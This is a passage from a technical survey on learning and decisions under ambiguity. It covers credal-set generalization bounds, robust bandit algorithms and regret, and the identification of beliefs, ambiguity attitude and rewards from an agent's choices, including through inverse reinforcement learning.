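with probability at least 1 − δ. Here B is the set of "bad" models, those whose error rate exceeds the bound under at least one member of C. As with expected utilities, it is enough to check the corners of C. The only change from the standard bound is that |B| replaces |H|, because a model that is good under every member does no harm if the learner picks it.

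Caprio and colleagues measured this improvement with 100 simple classifiers and δ = 0.05. The corners of their sets were normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table gives the diameter of each set, which is the largest total variation distance between two of its members and follows from the means.

| Means of the corners | Bad models at n = 10 | Credal bound | Standard bound | Diameter |
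|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 0 and 5 | 86 | 0.745 | 0.760 | almost 1 |
| −0.1, 0 and 0.1 | 80 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.08 |

A more diverse set makes more models bad under some member, so the bound grows with diversity, but it never exceeds the standard bound. The improvement is small because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of bad models. To halve the standard bound at n = 10, the designer would need a set under which only about two of the 100 models were bad. At n = 500, the two bounds differ by less than 0.0001.

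Without realizability, the bound has the usual square root, and a model counts as bad if its error rate on the sample is too far from its expected error rate under some corner. This version is less secure because the list of bad models depends on the sample, but the step of the proof that adds up their probabilities requires a list fixed in advance. The standard bound, which counts every model, doesn't have this problem. For infinite classes, Caprio and colleagues use the largest value over the corners of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Adding distributions to the set can raise this value but not lower it.

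None of these bounds covers a shift after fitting, because the examples come from the distribution on which the model will be judged. For a model fitted to data from P and used under another member Q, Caprio and colleagues add the diameter η of the set:

L_Q(ĥ) ≤ (log|B| + log(1/δ))/n + η.

The bound adds η because an error rate is the probability of an event, and no event's probability differs by more than η between two members of the set. This term grows one for one with the diversity of the set, and more data from P does not reduce it. It adds 8 percentage points in the second row of the table and almost 100 in the first, where the bound therefore allows the model to be wrong every time. If the three hospitals differ only in how often the correlation holds, η is 0.15. For the interval from 0.3 to 0.95, η would be 0.65, and the bound would allow a higher error rate than tossing a coin between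 two diagnoses.

### When the deployment distribution is outside the set

Caprio and colleagues list the assumption that P belongs to C as a limitation. They point to statistical tests that can check it and suggest updating C as new data arrive, but leave a guarantee that C contains P to future work.

A rough calculation shows how strong the assumption is with only three hospitals. Suppose the new hospital and the three earlier ones are a random sample from the same population. The new hospital's value of p is then equally likely to have any rank among the four, so it falls below all three earlier values with probability 1/4. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 19 earlier hospitals. The calculation doesn't apply if the new hospital differs systematically from the others, for example because it uses a different scanner.

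The damage from a false assumption depends on whether the learner has labelled deployment data. If it does, the standard bound still holds, and the designer in the first row of the table loses only the difference between 0.745 and 0.760. However, this is also the case in which the set contributes least. If the learner has data only from elsewhere in the set, the bound needs an extra term for the distance between the deployment distribution and the nearest member of C, which the learner can't determine from its training data.

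### Robust bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the result of the arm it chose. The usual theory assumes either that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards or that rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced an intermediate version, which later work renamed robust bandits. A hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set over outcomes, and the learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true.

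An imaginary adversary represents everything the hypotheses leave unspecified. It picks the true hypothesis h* before the game begins. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an arm x_t and the adversary picks any distribution in the credal set h*(x_t). The learner then sees an outcome y_t drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x_t, y_t). The adversary can change the distribution from round to round and react to the learner's earlier choices.

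In one of Kosoy's examples, a system sets a city's traffic lights. Residents make a roughly constant number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. Each hypothesis fixes the expected total but not the split. The system can therefore learn the total from experience while guarding against the worst split.

The worst-case value of an arm under a hypothesis h, and the best such value, are

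v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)] and V_h = max over x of v_h(x).

With V* as the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, the learner's regret after T rounds is

R_T = T·V* − E[r(x_1, y_1) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

This regret is the shortfall from what someone who knew h*, but not the adversary's choices, could have guaranteed. The minimax regret rule instead compares an act with the best alternative under each prior. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

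In the cue example, the two arms are the cue and the stable feature. Suppose one hypothesis allows any p from 0.6 to 0.95 in each round, and the other any p from 0.3 to 0.95. The cue has the best worst-case value under the narrow hypothesis (6), and the stable feature has the best under the wide one (5.3). A learner can begin with the cue and switch if its average payoff falls clearly below 6, so it has to learn about bad outcomes only if they occur. If the wide hypothesis is true but the correlation keeps holding in 70% of cases, the learner never discovers that the wide hypothesis is true, but it earns 7 per round and has no regret.

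A guarantee still requires that some hypothesis in the class be true. The designer can ensure this by adding a hypothesis that allows every p from 0 to 1, under which the stable feature guarantees 5. Not knowing the right set then lowers the benchmark, whereas in credal learning theory a wrong set can invalidate the bound.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the framework to problems in which each choice is a whole policy for a sequence of steps. Their learner forecasts the outcome of each action. The forecasts must be close to something the true hypothesis allows, and they must not overestimate the reward. The first requirement implies the second for ordinary hypotheses, but not for sets. For example, if the true hypothesis specifies only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it but is an overestimate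 if the reward is always 0.8.

Appel and Kosoy obtain both kinds of accuracy by treating the forecasts as odds in a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts stray from what it allows. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the reward. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit for long, which limits both kinds of error. Regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear bandits and for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

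### Efficient learning in the linear case

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, looked for a polynomial-time algorithm. They studied the case where arms lie in one ball and outcomes in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. The traffic hypothesis is an equation of this kind, since it fixes a sum but not how it is divided.

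They also require that the solutions of the equations never come close to merely touching the edge of the outcome ball. If a plane touches the ball at one point, moving the plane inwards by 1% of the ball's radius turns that point into a disc with about 14% of the ball's radius. A small error in estimating the equations could then cause a much larger error in the worst case.

Their simpler algorithm uses an ellipsoid to estimate which combinations of arms and expected outcomes are possible. The ellipsoid starts small and grows.

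1. If the estimate contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward according to the estimate.
2. It plays the arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

This learner is pessimistic about what the adversary will do within a hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because a small estimate leaves out bad outcomes that the learner has not yet seen. In the cue example, the same principle favours starting with the cue. The approach makes sense if early mistakes are tolerable. In a hospital, some patients would be harmed while the learner found out that the cue is unreliable.

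The regret comes from two kinds of block. A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add regret proportional to n, but the number of such blocks grows only with log n. In any other block, the average reward falls short of V* by at most about 1/√n, so the block adds about √n. There are at most T/n of these, so the total regret is roughly n log n + T/√n. Choosing n near T^(2/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

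The improved algorithm doesn't wait for a block to end before reacting to bad news. It scores each arm by

U(x) = min over y of [r(x, y) + λ·d(x, y)],

where d(x, y) is a squared distance that is small if earlier observations support the combination of x and y. This has the same form as the penalized rules for misspecification. The learner recalculates the penalty for the average outcome after every round and ends the block once n·d reaches 1, with n now the number of rounds played in the block. The number of blocks grows with log T, each costs about λ, and a further cost of about 1/λ arises in every round. The total is about λ log T + T/λ, and λ = √T gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants and logarithms.

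Choosing an arm is the difficult computation, and it means maximizing a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization with a fixed number of quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves this in polynomial time to any required accuracy. They report that they proved the T^(2/3) rate mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T when they gave it their notes.

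No learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary linear bandits, in which each arm's expected reward is fixed, are a special case of the robust problem, and their worst-case regret is known to grow at least that fast.

Efficiency is more fragile. Kosoy and Pathak show that the problem becomes NP-hard, and so almost certainly has no polynomial-time solution, after any one of several small changes:

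- the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball;
- the arms form a general region with flat faces;
- the equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters together.

The first change matters for classifiers because the possible probability assignments to a finite list of labels form a simplex. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

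### The worst-case benchmark

V* is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, which can be far below what was achievable in the actual environment. Suppose the class contains only the hypothesis that p lies between 0.3 and 0.95, and the correlation holds in 95% of cases throughout. A learner that always uses the stable feature earns 5.95 per case, while V* is 5.3, so its regret over 1,000 cases is −650. It has done better than the benchmark, but it has earned 5,950 when relying on the cue would have earned 9,500.

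Kosoy describes this "weaker notion of regret" as a trade-off for assuming less about the environment. A common alternative in bandit theory is to compare the learner with the single arm that would have done best against the adversary's actual choices. Appel and Kosoy avoid that benchmark because earlier work found a family of decision problems in which regret against the best action grows exponentially with episode length.

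The hindsight benchmark can also be misleading when the environment reacts to the learner. A different setting of the traffic lights might seem better in hindsight on every day of the past year, but drivers would have changed their routes if the city had used it. By contrast, someone who knew the true hypothesis could have earned V* per round, because V* accounts for every reaction the hypothesis allows.

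A richer class of hypotheses makes the benchmark more demanding. Appel and Kosoy note that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a learner with low regret against all of them earns at least about what the most favourable true one guarantees. If the class in the cue example also contained the hypothesis that p is always between 0.9 and 0.95, the learner would have to earn close to 9 per case, and always using the stable feature would no longer be good enough. But the narrow hypothesis has to hold in every round. If the correlation failed badly for one week in the year, that hypothesis would be false, and the learner would be guaranteed only what the wider ones support. Adding hypotheses also gives the learner more to rule out, which raises the regret bound.

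With only a few arms, the designer can use a stronger benchmark than the worst-case one. Kosoy and Pathak point out that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to ordinary adversarial bandits, for which the standard algorithm Exp3 has regret of order √T against the best single arm in hindsight. In the cue example, with p at 0.95 throughout, Exp3 would eventually average close to 9.5 per case without any hypotheses about p. The worst-case benchmark is more useful when there are too many arms to try separately and rewards don't vary smoothly between them.

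## Identification theory: separating beliefs from ambiguity attitude

Decision rules and learning guarantees for sets of priors start from a specified set. An auditor examining a finished system may have no specification and may see only the system's choices. Identification theory studies how much the auditor could learn about the system's set from unlimited choices between bets. Economists worked out most of the results for human subjects, but the algebra applies to any agent that follows one of these decision rules.

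### Betting for and against the correlation

In the cue example, a maxmin agent whose set of priors contains every p from 0.3 to 0.95 picks the stable feature, as does an expected-utility agent with the single prior p = 0.3. We cannot distinguish these agents by observing more choices of this kind, because 0.3 is the worst prior in that set for any option that does better if the correlation holds.

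The agents disagree about options that pay more if the correlation fails. Suppose the auditor offers a choice between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 10 if the correlation fails. The expected-utility agent values the bet at 7 and accepts it. The maxmin agent's worst prior is now p = 0.95, so it values the bet at 0.5 and takes the sure 2.

A pair of complementary bets also measures the width of the maxmin agent's interval. The expected-utility agent values a bet of 10 on the correlation at 3 and a bet of 10 against it at 7, which add up to the full prize. The maxmin agent values the same bets at 3 and 0.5, which add up to 6.5 less than the prize. Dividing this shortfall by the prize gives the width of the interval, 0.65.

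Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci cite a test of this kind by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, who asked 90 pedestrians in Berkeley to price complementary bets on the temperature in San Francisco and Istanbul, with a prize of $100. On average, the pedestrians would pay a total of about $41 for the two San Francisco bets and $25 for the two Istanbul bets. Risk aversion also lowers what people will pay, so ambiguity may not explain the whole shortfall from $100. The price difference between the familiar and the unfamiliar city is better evidence of ambiguity's effect.

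### A large set or a severe attitude

The measurement of 0.65 assumed that the agent uses maxmin. Suppose instead that it uses alpha-maxmin over an interval from a to b, with weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best. It then values bets on the correlation as if p were αa + (1 − α)b, and bets against it as if p were αb + (1 − α)a. These two numbers determine every choice between bets on whether the correlation holds, but they depend on three unknowns, a, b and α.

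| Interval for p | α | p used for bets on the correlation | p used for bets against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.43 to 0.82 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

The three agents in the table make the same choice from every menu of such bets. An observer can recover the midpoint of the interval, 0.625, and the product (2α − 1)(b − a), which is 0.39 for all three. The observer cannot tell how much of that product comes from a wide interval and how much from a severe attitude to ambiguity. If α is 1/2, the product is zero whatever the width, and the agent behaves as if it were sure of the midpoint. Hartmann (2021) calls this multiplicity of representations a well-known feature of the model. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from single-case bets whether the agent treats p = 0.3 as possible.

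Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a maxmin agent's set is unique. Their theorem is consistent with the table because it establishes uniqueness only for an observer who describes the agent by a minimum. All three agents satisfy the theorem's axioms, and the theorem gives each of them the interval from 0.43 to 0.82. An observer who assumed α = 0.8 would also find only one interval that fits, but a different one. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci make the same criticism, namely that the set appears in the theorem only because an axiom has already fixed the agent's attitude to hedging.

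### Unambiguous preference

To avoid fixing the attitude in advance, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci look for preferences that hedging cannot reverse. An agent unambiguously prefers f to g if it finds

λf + (1 − λ)h at least as good as λg + (1 − λ)h

for every act h and every λ above 0 and up to 1.

The maxmin agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.95 prefers the stable feature to the cue, because their worst expected payoffs are 5.3 and 3. If we mix each option half and half with a bet that pays 10 if the correlation fails, the mixture with the cue pays 5 in both states. The mixture with the stable feature pays 3 if the correlation holds and 7.5 if it fails, so its worst expected payoff is about 3.2. The agent now prefers the mixture with the cue, so its original preference was not unambiguous. An expected-utility agent never reverses its preference this way.

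Using Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than uncertainty aversion, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci prove that there is exactly one closed, convex set C such that the agent unambiguously prefers f to g when f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in C. This is Bewley's unanimity ranking, but here the observer derives it from an agent that can rank all acts. The agent's full ranking is like alpha-maxmin over C, except that the weight on the worst case can differ between acts. The weight must be the same for acts that order the priors in C identically, as the cue and the stable feature do.

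For the three agents in the table, however, C is the interval from 0.43 to 0.82 and the weight on the worst case is always 1. The definition selects one of the three descriptions without showing that it is the right one. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) prove a general result of this kind in *The α-MEU model*. With finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin preference satisfies Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci's axioms for that model only if it is pure maxmin or its optimistic opposite. Intermediate attitudes may need infinitely many states, and Eichberger and colleagues give an example where the states are the numbers from 0 to 1.

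Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci acknowledge two further limits. If an agent notices ambiguity but ignores it when choosing, C contains a single prior. If an agent violates independence even when it knows the odds, as many people do in experiments, C is too large, because the method attributes every violation to ambiguity.

### Relevant measures

Bets on a long series of cases can separate the agents in the table, although bets on a single case cannot. *Perceived Ambiguity and Relevant Measures* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and Seo, 2014) studies an agent that repeatedly faces the same uncertain situation and regards the repetitions as interchangeable. The agent can then bet on long-run frequencies.

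Suppose an alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.8 thinks that the correlation will hold in either 30% or 95% of deployment cases. A bet that pays 10 if the long-run frequency is 30% is certain to win under one hypothesis and lose under the other, so the agent values it at (1 − α) × 10 = 2. The observer can calculate α from this value. A maxmin agent that considers only 43% and 82% possible values the same bet at 0, although the two agents agree on every bet about a single case.

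Klibanoff and colleagues call a distribution relevant if, for every small neighbourhood around it, the agent strictly prefers some act f to some act g even though both give the same chances of each outcome under every repeated distribution outside the neighbourhood. Only a distribution inside the neighbourhood can explain such a preference. They prove that a distribution is not relevant exactly when the agent ignores what happens if long-run frequencies fall close to it. For alpha-maxmin agents with a finite set of repeated distributions, the relevant distributions are exactly the members of that set. For the smooth model, they are the distributions in the support of the weights μ.

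They also prove that, under a mild condition, two agents whose only difference is ambiguity aversion must have the same relevant distributions. Alpha-maxmin agents meet the condition when α is strictly between 0 and 1. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci's set C doesn't have this property, because it partly reflects ambiguity attitude. If the agent that considers 30% and 95% raises α from 0.8 to 0.9, its C for a single case widens from 0.43–0.82 to about 0.37–0.89, although it still considers the same two frequencies.

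The method needs a series of interchangeable cases, which distribution shift may not provide. Klibanoff and colleagues relax this requirement so that only cases with the same description, such as the same type of scanner, must be interchangeable, but each description must still recur infinitely often. A long finite series can approximate this, since a thousand cases are easily enough to distinguish a frequency of 30% from one of 95%. A change that happens only once has no long-run frequency to bet on. Relevance shows only which distributions matter to the agent, not how much weight the agent gives them.

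### Identifiable smooth ambiguity

In the smooth model, an observer must recover both the weights μ on the priors and the curved function φ that describes the attitude toward ambiguity. Denti and Pomatto (2022) showed how to recover the beliefs from choices when the priors are identifiable, which means that a full description of what happened reveals which prior was right. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) states this condition for a finite set of states. There must be a rule k that assigns a prior to each state, such that every prior p gives probability 1 to the set of states to which k assigns p.

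The priors p = 0.3 and p = 0.95 fail this condition if the only states are "the correlation holds" and "the correlation fails", since both priors give both states positive probability. They can satisfy it if each state also specifies which scanner the clinic has and each scanner has its own value of p. The states then form one cell per scanner, and the agent has conditional probabilities within each cell and a weight for each cell.

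Ozbek gives a procedure for measuring these quantities, starting from an act that pays the same amount v in every state.

1. The observer raises the payoff slightly in one state and lowers it in another, looking for a rate of exchange at which the agent stays indifferent to small changes in either direction. Such a rate exists only for states in the same cell, and it equals the ratio of their probabilities. For a scanner with p = 0.95, a gain of 0.01 if the correlation holds offsets a loss of 0.19 if it fails.
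2. The observer then trades off payoffs between cells. These trades recover the weights of the cells and the shape of φ near v. The procedure needs at least three cells, so that a third can balance changes in the other two.

The first step requires a suitably curved φ. Then a small transfer between scanners changes the act's value even when the average payoff stays the same, so no exact rate of exchange exists between cells. If φ is linear, such a rate exists for every pair of states, so the observer can't find the cells. The observer then learns only the overall probability of each state, because an ambiguity-neutral agent makes the same choices however its uncertainty divides into cells.

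### Ambiguity that depends on how well off the agent is

Both the set of priors and the attitude toward ambiguity might change with the agent's situation. Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido found in experiments that people tend to become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off overall. Ozbek (2026) cites this finding in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* and allows for it by giving the agent a separate capacity at each level of well-being v. A capacity assigns a weight to every event, but the weights of an event and its complement need not add up to 1.

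An auditor can measure an event's weight from one indifference. If the agent is indifferent between a sure v and an act that yields v + a when the event occurs and v − b when it doesn't, the weight is b/(a + b). The maxmin agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.95 is indifferent when it would gain 7 if the correlation holds and lose 3 if it fails, so the weight of the correlation holding is 0.3. The weight of it failing is 0.05. Both weights stay the same at every v, so an auditor who found a weight of 0.3 at one level and 0.4 at another could reject the hypothesis that the agent has a fixed set of priors and a fixed ambiguity attitude.

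The auditor still wouldn't know which of the two had changed. Ozbek says a change in the capacity may come from perceived ambiguity, attitude or both. The later paper, *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, separates them by repeating the two-step procedure at each level, assuming the cells stay the same. If the rate of exchange within a scanner's cell changes with v, the agent's beliefs have changed. Conclusions about attitude are less secure because more than one version of φ can fit the choices at a given level. Ozbek therefore warns that a difference between the fitted functions does not by itself prove a difference in attitude.

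### Risk aversion and known odds

An observer can also mistake distrust of a model for risk aversion. The multiplier rule values an act at −θ log E_q[e^(−f/θ)], where q is the reference distribution. This ranks acts in the same order as the expectation of −e^(−f/θ) under q, which is ordinary expected utility with the single prior q and a more concave utility function. Strzalecki points out that an observer therefore cannot use choices between acts to distinguish an agent who distrusts q from a more risk-averse agent who trusts it, unless the observer can also offer lotteries with known odds.

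Suppose the payoffs in the cue example are sums of money, the reference probability is 0.9 and θ = 2. A multiplier agent whose utility is linear in money and an expected-utility agent with p = 0.9 and the utility function −e^(−x/2) both value the cue at 4.49. A lottery that pays 10 with a known probability of 0.9 distinguishes them. The multiplier agent trusts the stated odds and values the lottery at 9, while the expected-utility agent still values it at 4.49 because it treats known and estimated probabilities alike. The test works only if the agent believes the stated odds.

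An observer can tell some agents apart only by offering them lotteries over acts. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) model an agent that chooses its own set of priors before applying maxmin, where choosing a smaller set takes more mental effort. This agent dislikes a coin flip between a bet on the temperature in Athens and a bet on the temperature in Beijing, because it has to think about both cities. Akita and Nakamura construct such an agent whose choices between acts exactly match those of an expected utility maximizer.

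### State-dependent utility

Known odds don't help if a payoff is worth more to the agent in one state than in another. A correct diagnosis might matter more where the correlation fails, for example because the patients there are sicker. Suppose an agent has p = 0.9 but each unit of payoff counts 21 times as much when the correlation fails. If an act pays x when the correlation holds and y when it fails, the agent values it at

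0.9x + 0.1 × 21y = 3(0.3x + 0.7y).

This agent therefore makes the same choices as one with p = 0.3 and ordinary utility. Its complementary bets are worth the same as a sure 3 and a sure 7, so the test correctly finds a single prior but puts it at 0.3 instead of 0.9.

The monotonicity axioms in these theorems don't exclude the problem. They rule out an agent that ranks outcomes differently in different states, but this agent ranks them the same way in every state, and only how much they matter to it varies. Ozbek notes that if each state has its own utility function, the observer needs a common scale even to say in which state an act yields more utility. Choices between acts cannot supply that scale. The priors in all of these theorems are therefore unique only if we adopt the convention that utility has the same scale in every state.

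### Mixing bets

*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) turns the complementary-bet test into a practical procedure. The agent divides a stock of lottery tickets between an event and its complement. If the event occurs, the agent keeps a fraction q of the tickets it placed on the event. If not, it keeps a fraction 1 − q of the tickets it placed on the complement. Its chance of winning a fixed prize equals the share of the original stock it keeps. Because there is only one prize, the curvature of utility over money doesn't affect the choice.

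With q = 0.5, the two agents from the complementary-bet test value the following divisions at these chances of winning.

| Tickets | Maxmin, p from 0.3 to 0.95 | Expected utility, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All on the correlation holding | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All on the correlation failing | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| Half on each | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The maxmin agent splits its tickets, and the expected-utility agent puts them all on failure. In general, a maxmin agent splits exactly when 1 − q lies inside its interval, placing a share 1 − q on the event so that its chance of winning is q(1 − q) whether or not the event occurs. An expected-utility agent has no reason to split except at the one value of q where it is indifferent. By varying q, an auditor could trace the maxmin agent's interval from 0.3 to 0.95.

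For ambiguity-averse agents that follow a smooth or variational rule, Schmidt proves that the range over which they split lies inside the interval of probabilities they consider, but it can be much narrower. An agent using the multiplier rule considers every p from 0 to 1. With a reference probability of 0.9 and θ = 2, if the prize is worth 1 unit of utility, the agent splits only when 1 − q is between about 0.90 and 0.94. If the prize is worth 10, the range is from about 0.09 to almost 1. A narrow range at low stakes is therefore weak evidence that the agent considers a narrow set of probabilities.

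Mixing bets does not remove the confound in alpha-maxmin. The agent with α = 0.8 and the interval from 0.3 to 0.95 would split between 0.43 and 0.82, just like a maxmin agent whose interval runs from 0.43 to 0.82. If the agent likes ambiguity, we also can't learn the size of the set from this procedure.

Schmidt tried a simplified version on 43 people, who could win €10. An urn held 90 balls, of which 30 were blue and an unknown number, from 0 to 60, were dotted. About 45% of the subjects split their tickets for at least two values of q when betting on a dotted ball. About 15% did so when betting on a blue ball, although they knew its probability was 1/3. Known odds give no reason to split for more than one value of q, so the procedure's false positive rate may be about 15%. Subjects split almost as much when betting on whether another participant would defect in a prisoner's dilemma as when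 betting on a dotted ball.

Schmidt paid out only one randomly chosen bet to discourage subjects from hedging across the series. The theorems require the agent to judge each bet separately. An agent that treats the series as one gamble can hedge by betting everything on the event in some rounds and everything on its complement in others. It may then never split its tickets within a round, even if its set of priors is wide.

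## Identification theory: what a trained policy reveals about its priors

An auditor who offers a system bets knows the payoffs because the auditor sets them. An observer who only watches a trained system at work sees its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, but doesn't know what reward the system pursues, which prior probabilities it uses, or what decision rule combines them.

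Suppose the system in the cue example works at a clinic where the correlation holds in 90% of cases, and the system relies on the stable feature. With the example's payoffs and p = 0.9, an expected-utility maximizer would rely on the cue, which has an expected utility of 9, compared with 5.9 for the stable feature. At least three explanations fit what the observer sees.

| Explanation | Cue's payoff if the correlation holds | Probabilities | Decision rule |
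|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic belief | 10 | p = 0.3 | expected utility |
| Different reward | 6 | p = 0.9 | expected utility |
| Caution | 10 | every p from 0.3 to 0.95 | maxmin expected utility |

The explanations matter because they lead to different predictions. Given conclusive evidence from the clinic that p is 0.9, the system would switch to the cue if it were pessimistic or cautious, but not if it had the different reward.

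Behaviour on training inputs reveals even less. If the scanner's mark and the look of the tissue point to the same diagnosis in every training image, a policy that follows the mark and one that follows the tissue give identical answers there. Only images where the mark and the tissue point to different diagnoses can separate the two policies, and the training data may contain none.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

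Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. Economists study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the standard model, an agent in state s takes action a, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). A discount factor β between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards.

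Real choices look partly random, so a common assumption is that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ measures the randomness. The policy π then satisfies

σ log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, for example, the cue's advantage of 3.1 means that the system relies on it about 96% of the time. An observer who knows σ can calculate the advantage from this rate, but can't learn the two expected payoffs separately.

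Rawat and Rust conclude that, without further restrictions, the policy does not jointly determine the reward, the beliefs T and the discount factor. With three states and two actions, there are 19 unknowns (6 rewards, 12 free transition probabilities and a discount factor), but the policy provides only 3 numbers.

The reward remains ambiguous even if the observer knows T and β. For any function h of the state, the reward

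r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′)T(s′|s, a) − h(s), summed over the next states s′,

leads to the same policy as r. This is potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Along any path, the amount βh(s′) added at one step cancels the amount subtracted at the next. The total therefore changes only by h of the starting state, which the agent can't affect.

The cancellation depends on T. In a two-step version of the cue example, the system makes its choice, receives nothing, and then collects the payoff of the resulting outcome. Let β be 1, and let h equal the payoff in each outcome state and zero elsewhere. At p = 0.9, the shaped reward gives an immediate 9 for relying on the cue or 5.9 for relying on the stable feature, and nothing for the outcome. Both reward functions favour the cue. If p falls to 0.3 and the system knows it, the original reward favours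 the stable feature by 5.3 to 3, while the shaped reward still favours the cue by 9 to 5.9. No amount of behaviour at p = 0.9 can distinguish the original reward for good outcomes from the shaped reward for using the cue.

Justin Fu and colleagues showed the practical effect in 2018 with a simulated four-legged robot. As Rawat and Rust describe it, one imitation method learned a reward that depended on the training dynamics, and its robot failed completely when the researchers disabled two legs. With another method, which separates the reward from a shaping term, the robot learned a new crawling gait. But the proof that this method finds the right reward assumes deterministic dynamics and a reward that doesn't depend on the action.

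Some predictions hold for every reward function that fits. If the hospital added 4 to the payoff of the stable feature and left p at 0.9, both reward functions in the two-step example would rank it higher, by 9.9 to 9. An observer can predict how the system would respond to this bonus without knowing which reward is right, but would need more information to predict its response to a change in p.

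### Models of how rewards lead to behaviour

To infer a reward, an observer needs a behavioural model, which specifies how rewards lead to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterizes the ambiguity left by three common models.

If the agent is optimal, its policy reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition from Ng and Stuart Russell for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a the matrix if the agent always took action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

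(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)^(−1)R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − βP_π)^(−1)R gives the total discounted reward from each state under the policy, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy pays. Many rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

The other two models assume the agent chooses randomly, so they use more of the information in the policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but it values each action as if it would choose perfectly afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, and it includes future bonuses in its values. Suppose an action leads to a state with two options, each worth 5. With σ = 1 and no discounting, the Boltzmann-rational agent values that state at 5 and the maximum-entropy agent values it at 5 + log 2,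 or about 5.69. An observer who uses the wrong model attributes the difference of 0.69 to the reward.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state. In a single environment, only the reward's average over next states affects behaviour. A cue that gives a reward of 10 with probability p = 0.9 and 0 otherwise has the same effect as one that always gives 9.

The behavioural model is usually somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, while psychologists have found that often neither is true. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved. Caution can produce a similar error. If an observer assumes expected utility with p = 0.9 and watches the maxmin system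 from the table choose the stable feature, the observer will infer that the cue yields less than about 6.6 when the correlation holds, although it actually yields 10.

Collecting preferences instead of actions doesn't remove the dependence on a model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare two short segments of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. The alternative in their paper assumes that people tend to prefer the segment whose actions fall less short of optimal ones:

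regret of a segment = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], summed over its steps,

where V* and Q* are the values under the best policy. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps both have a sum of −2, even if one heads for the goal and the other heads away from it. The usual model treats them as equally good, while the regret model favours the one that heads for the goal.

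Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The usual model lacks this guarantee in several cases, such as when episodes vary in length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparison of two equally long segments, but it can change the reward per step from -1 to +1, so the agent would avoid the goal instead of seeking it. The regret model also predicted people's choices better in their experiment. However, its guarantee assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less plausible in tasks they don't understand.

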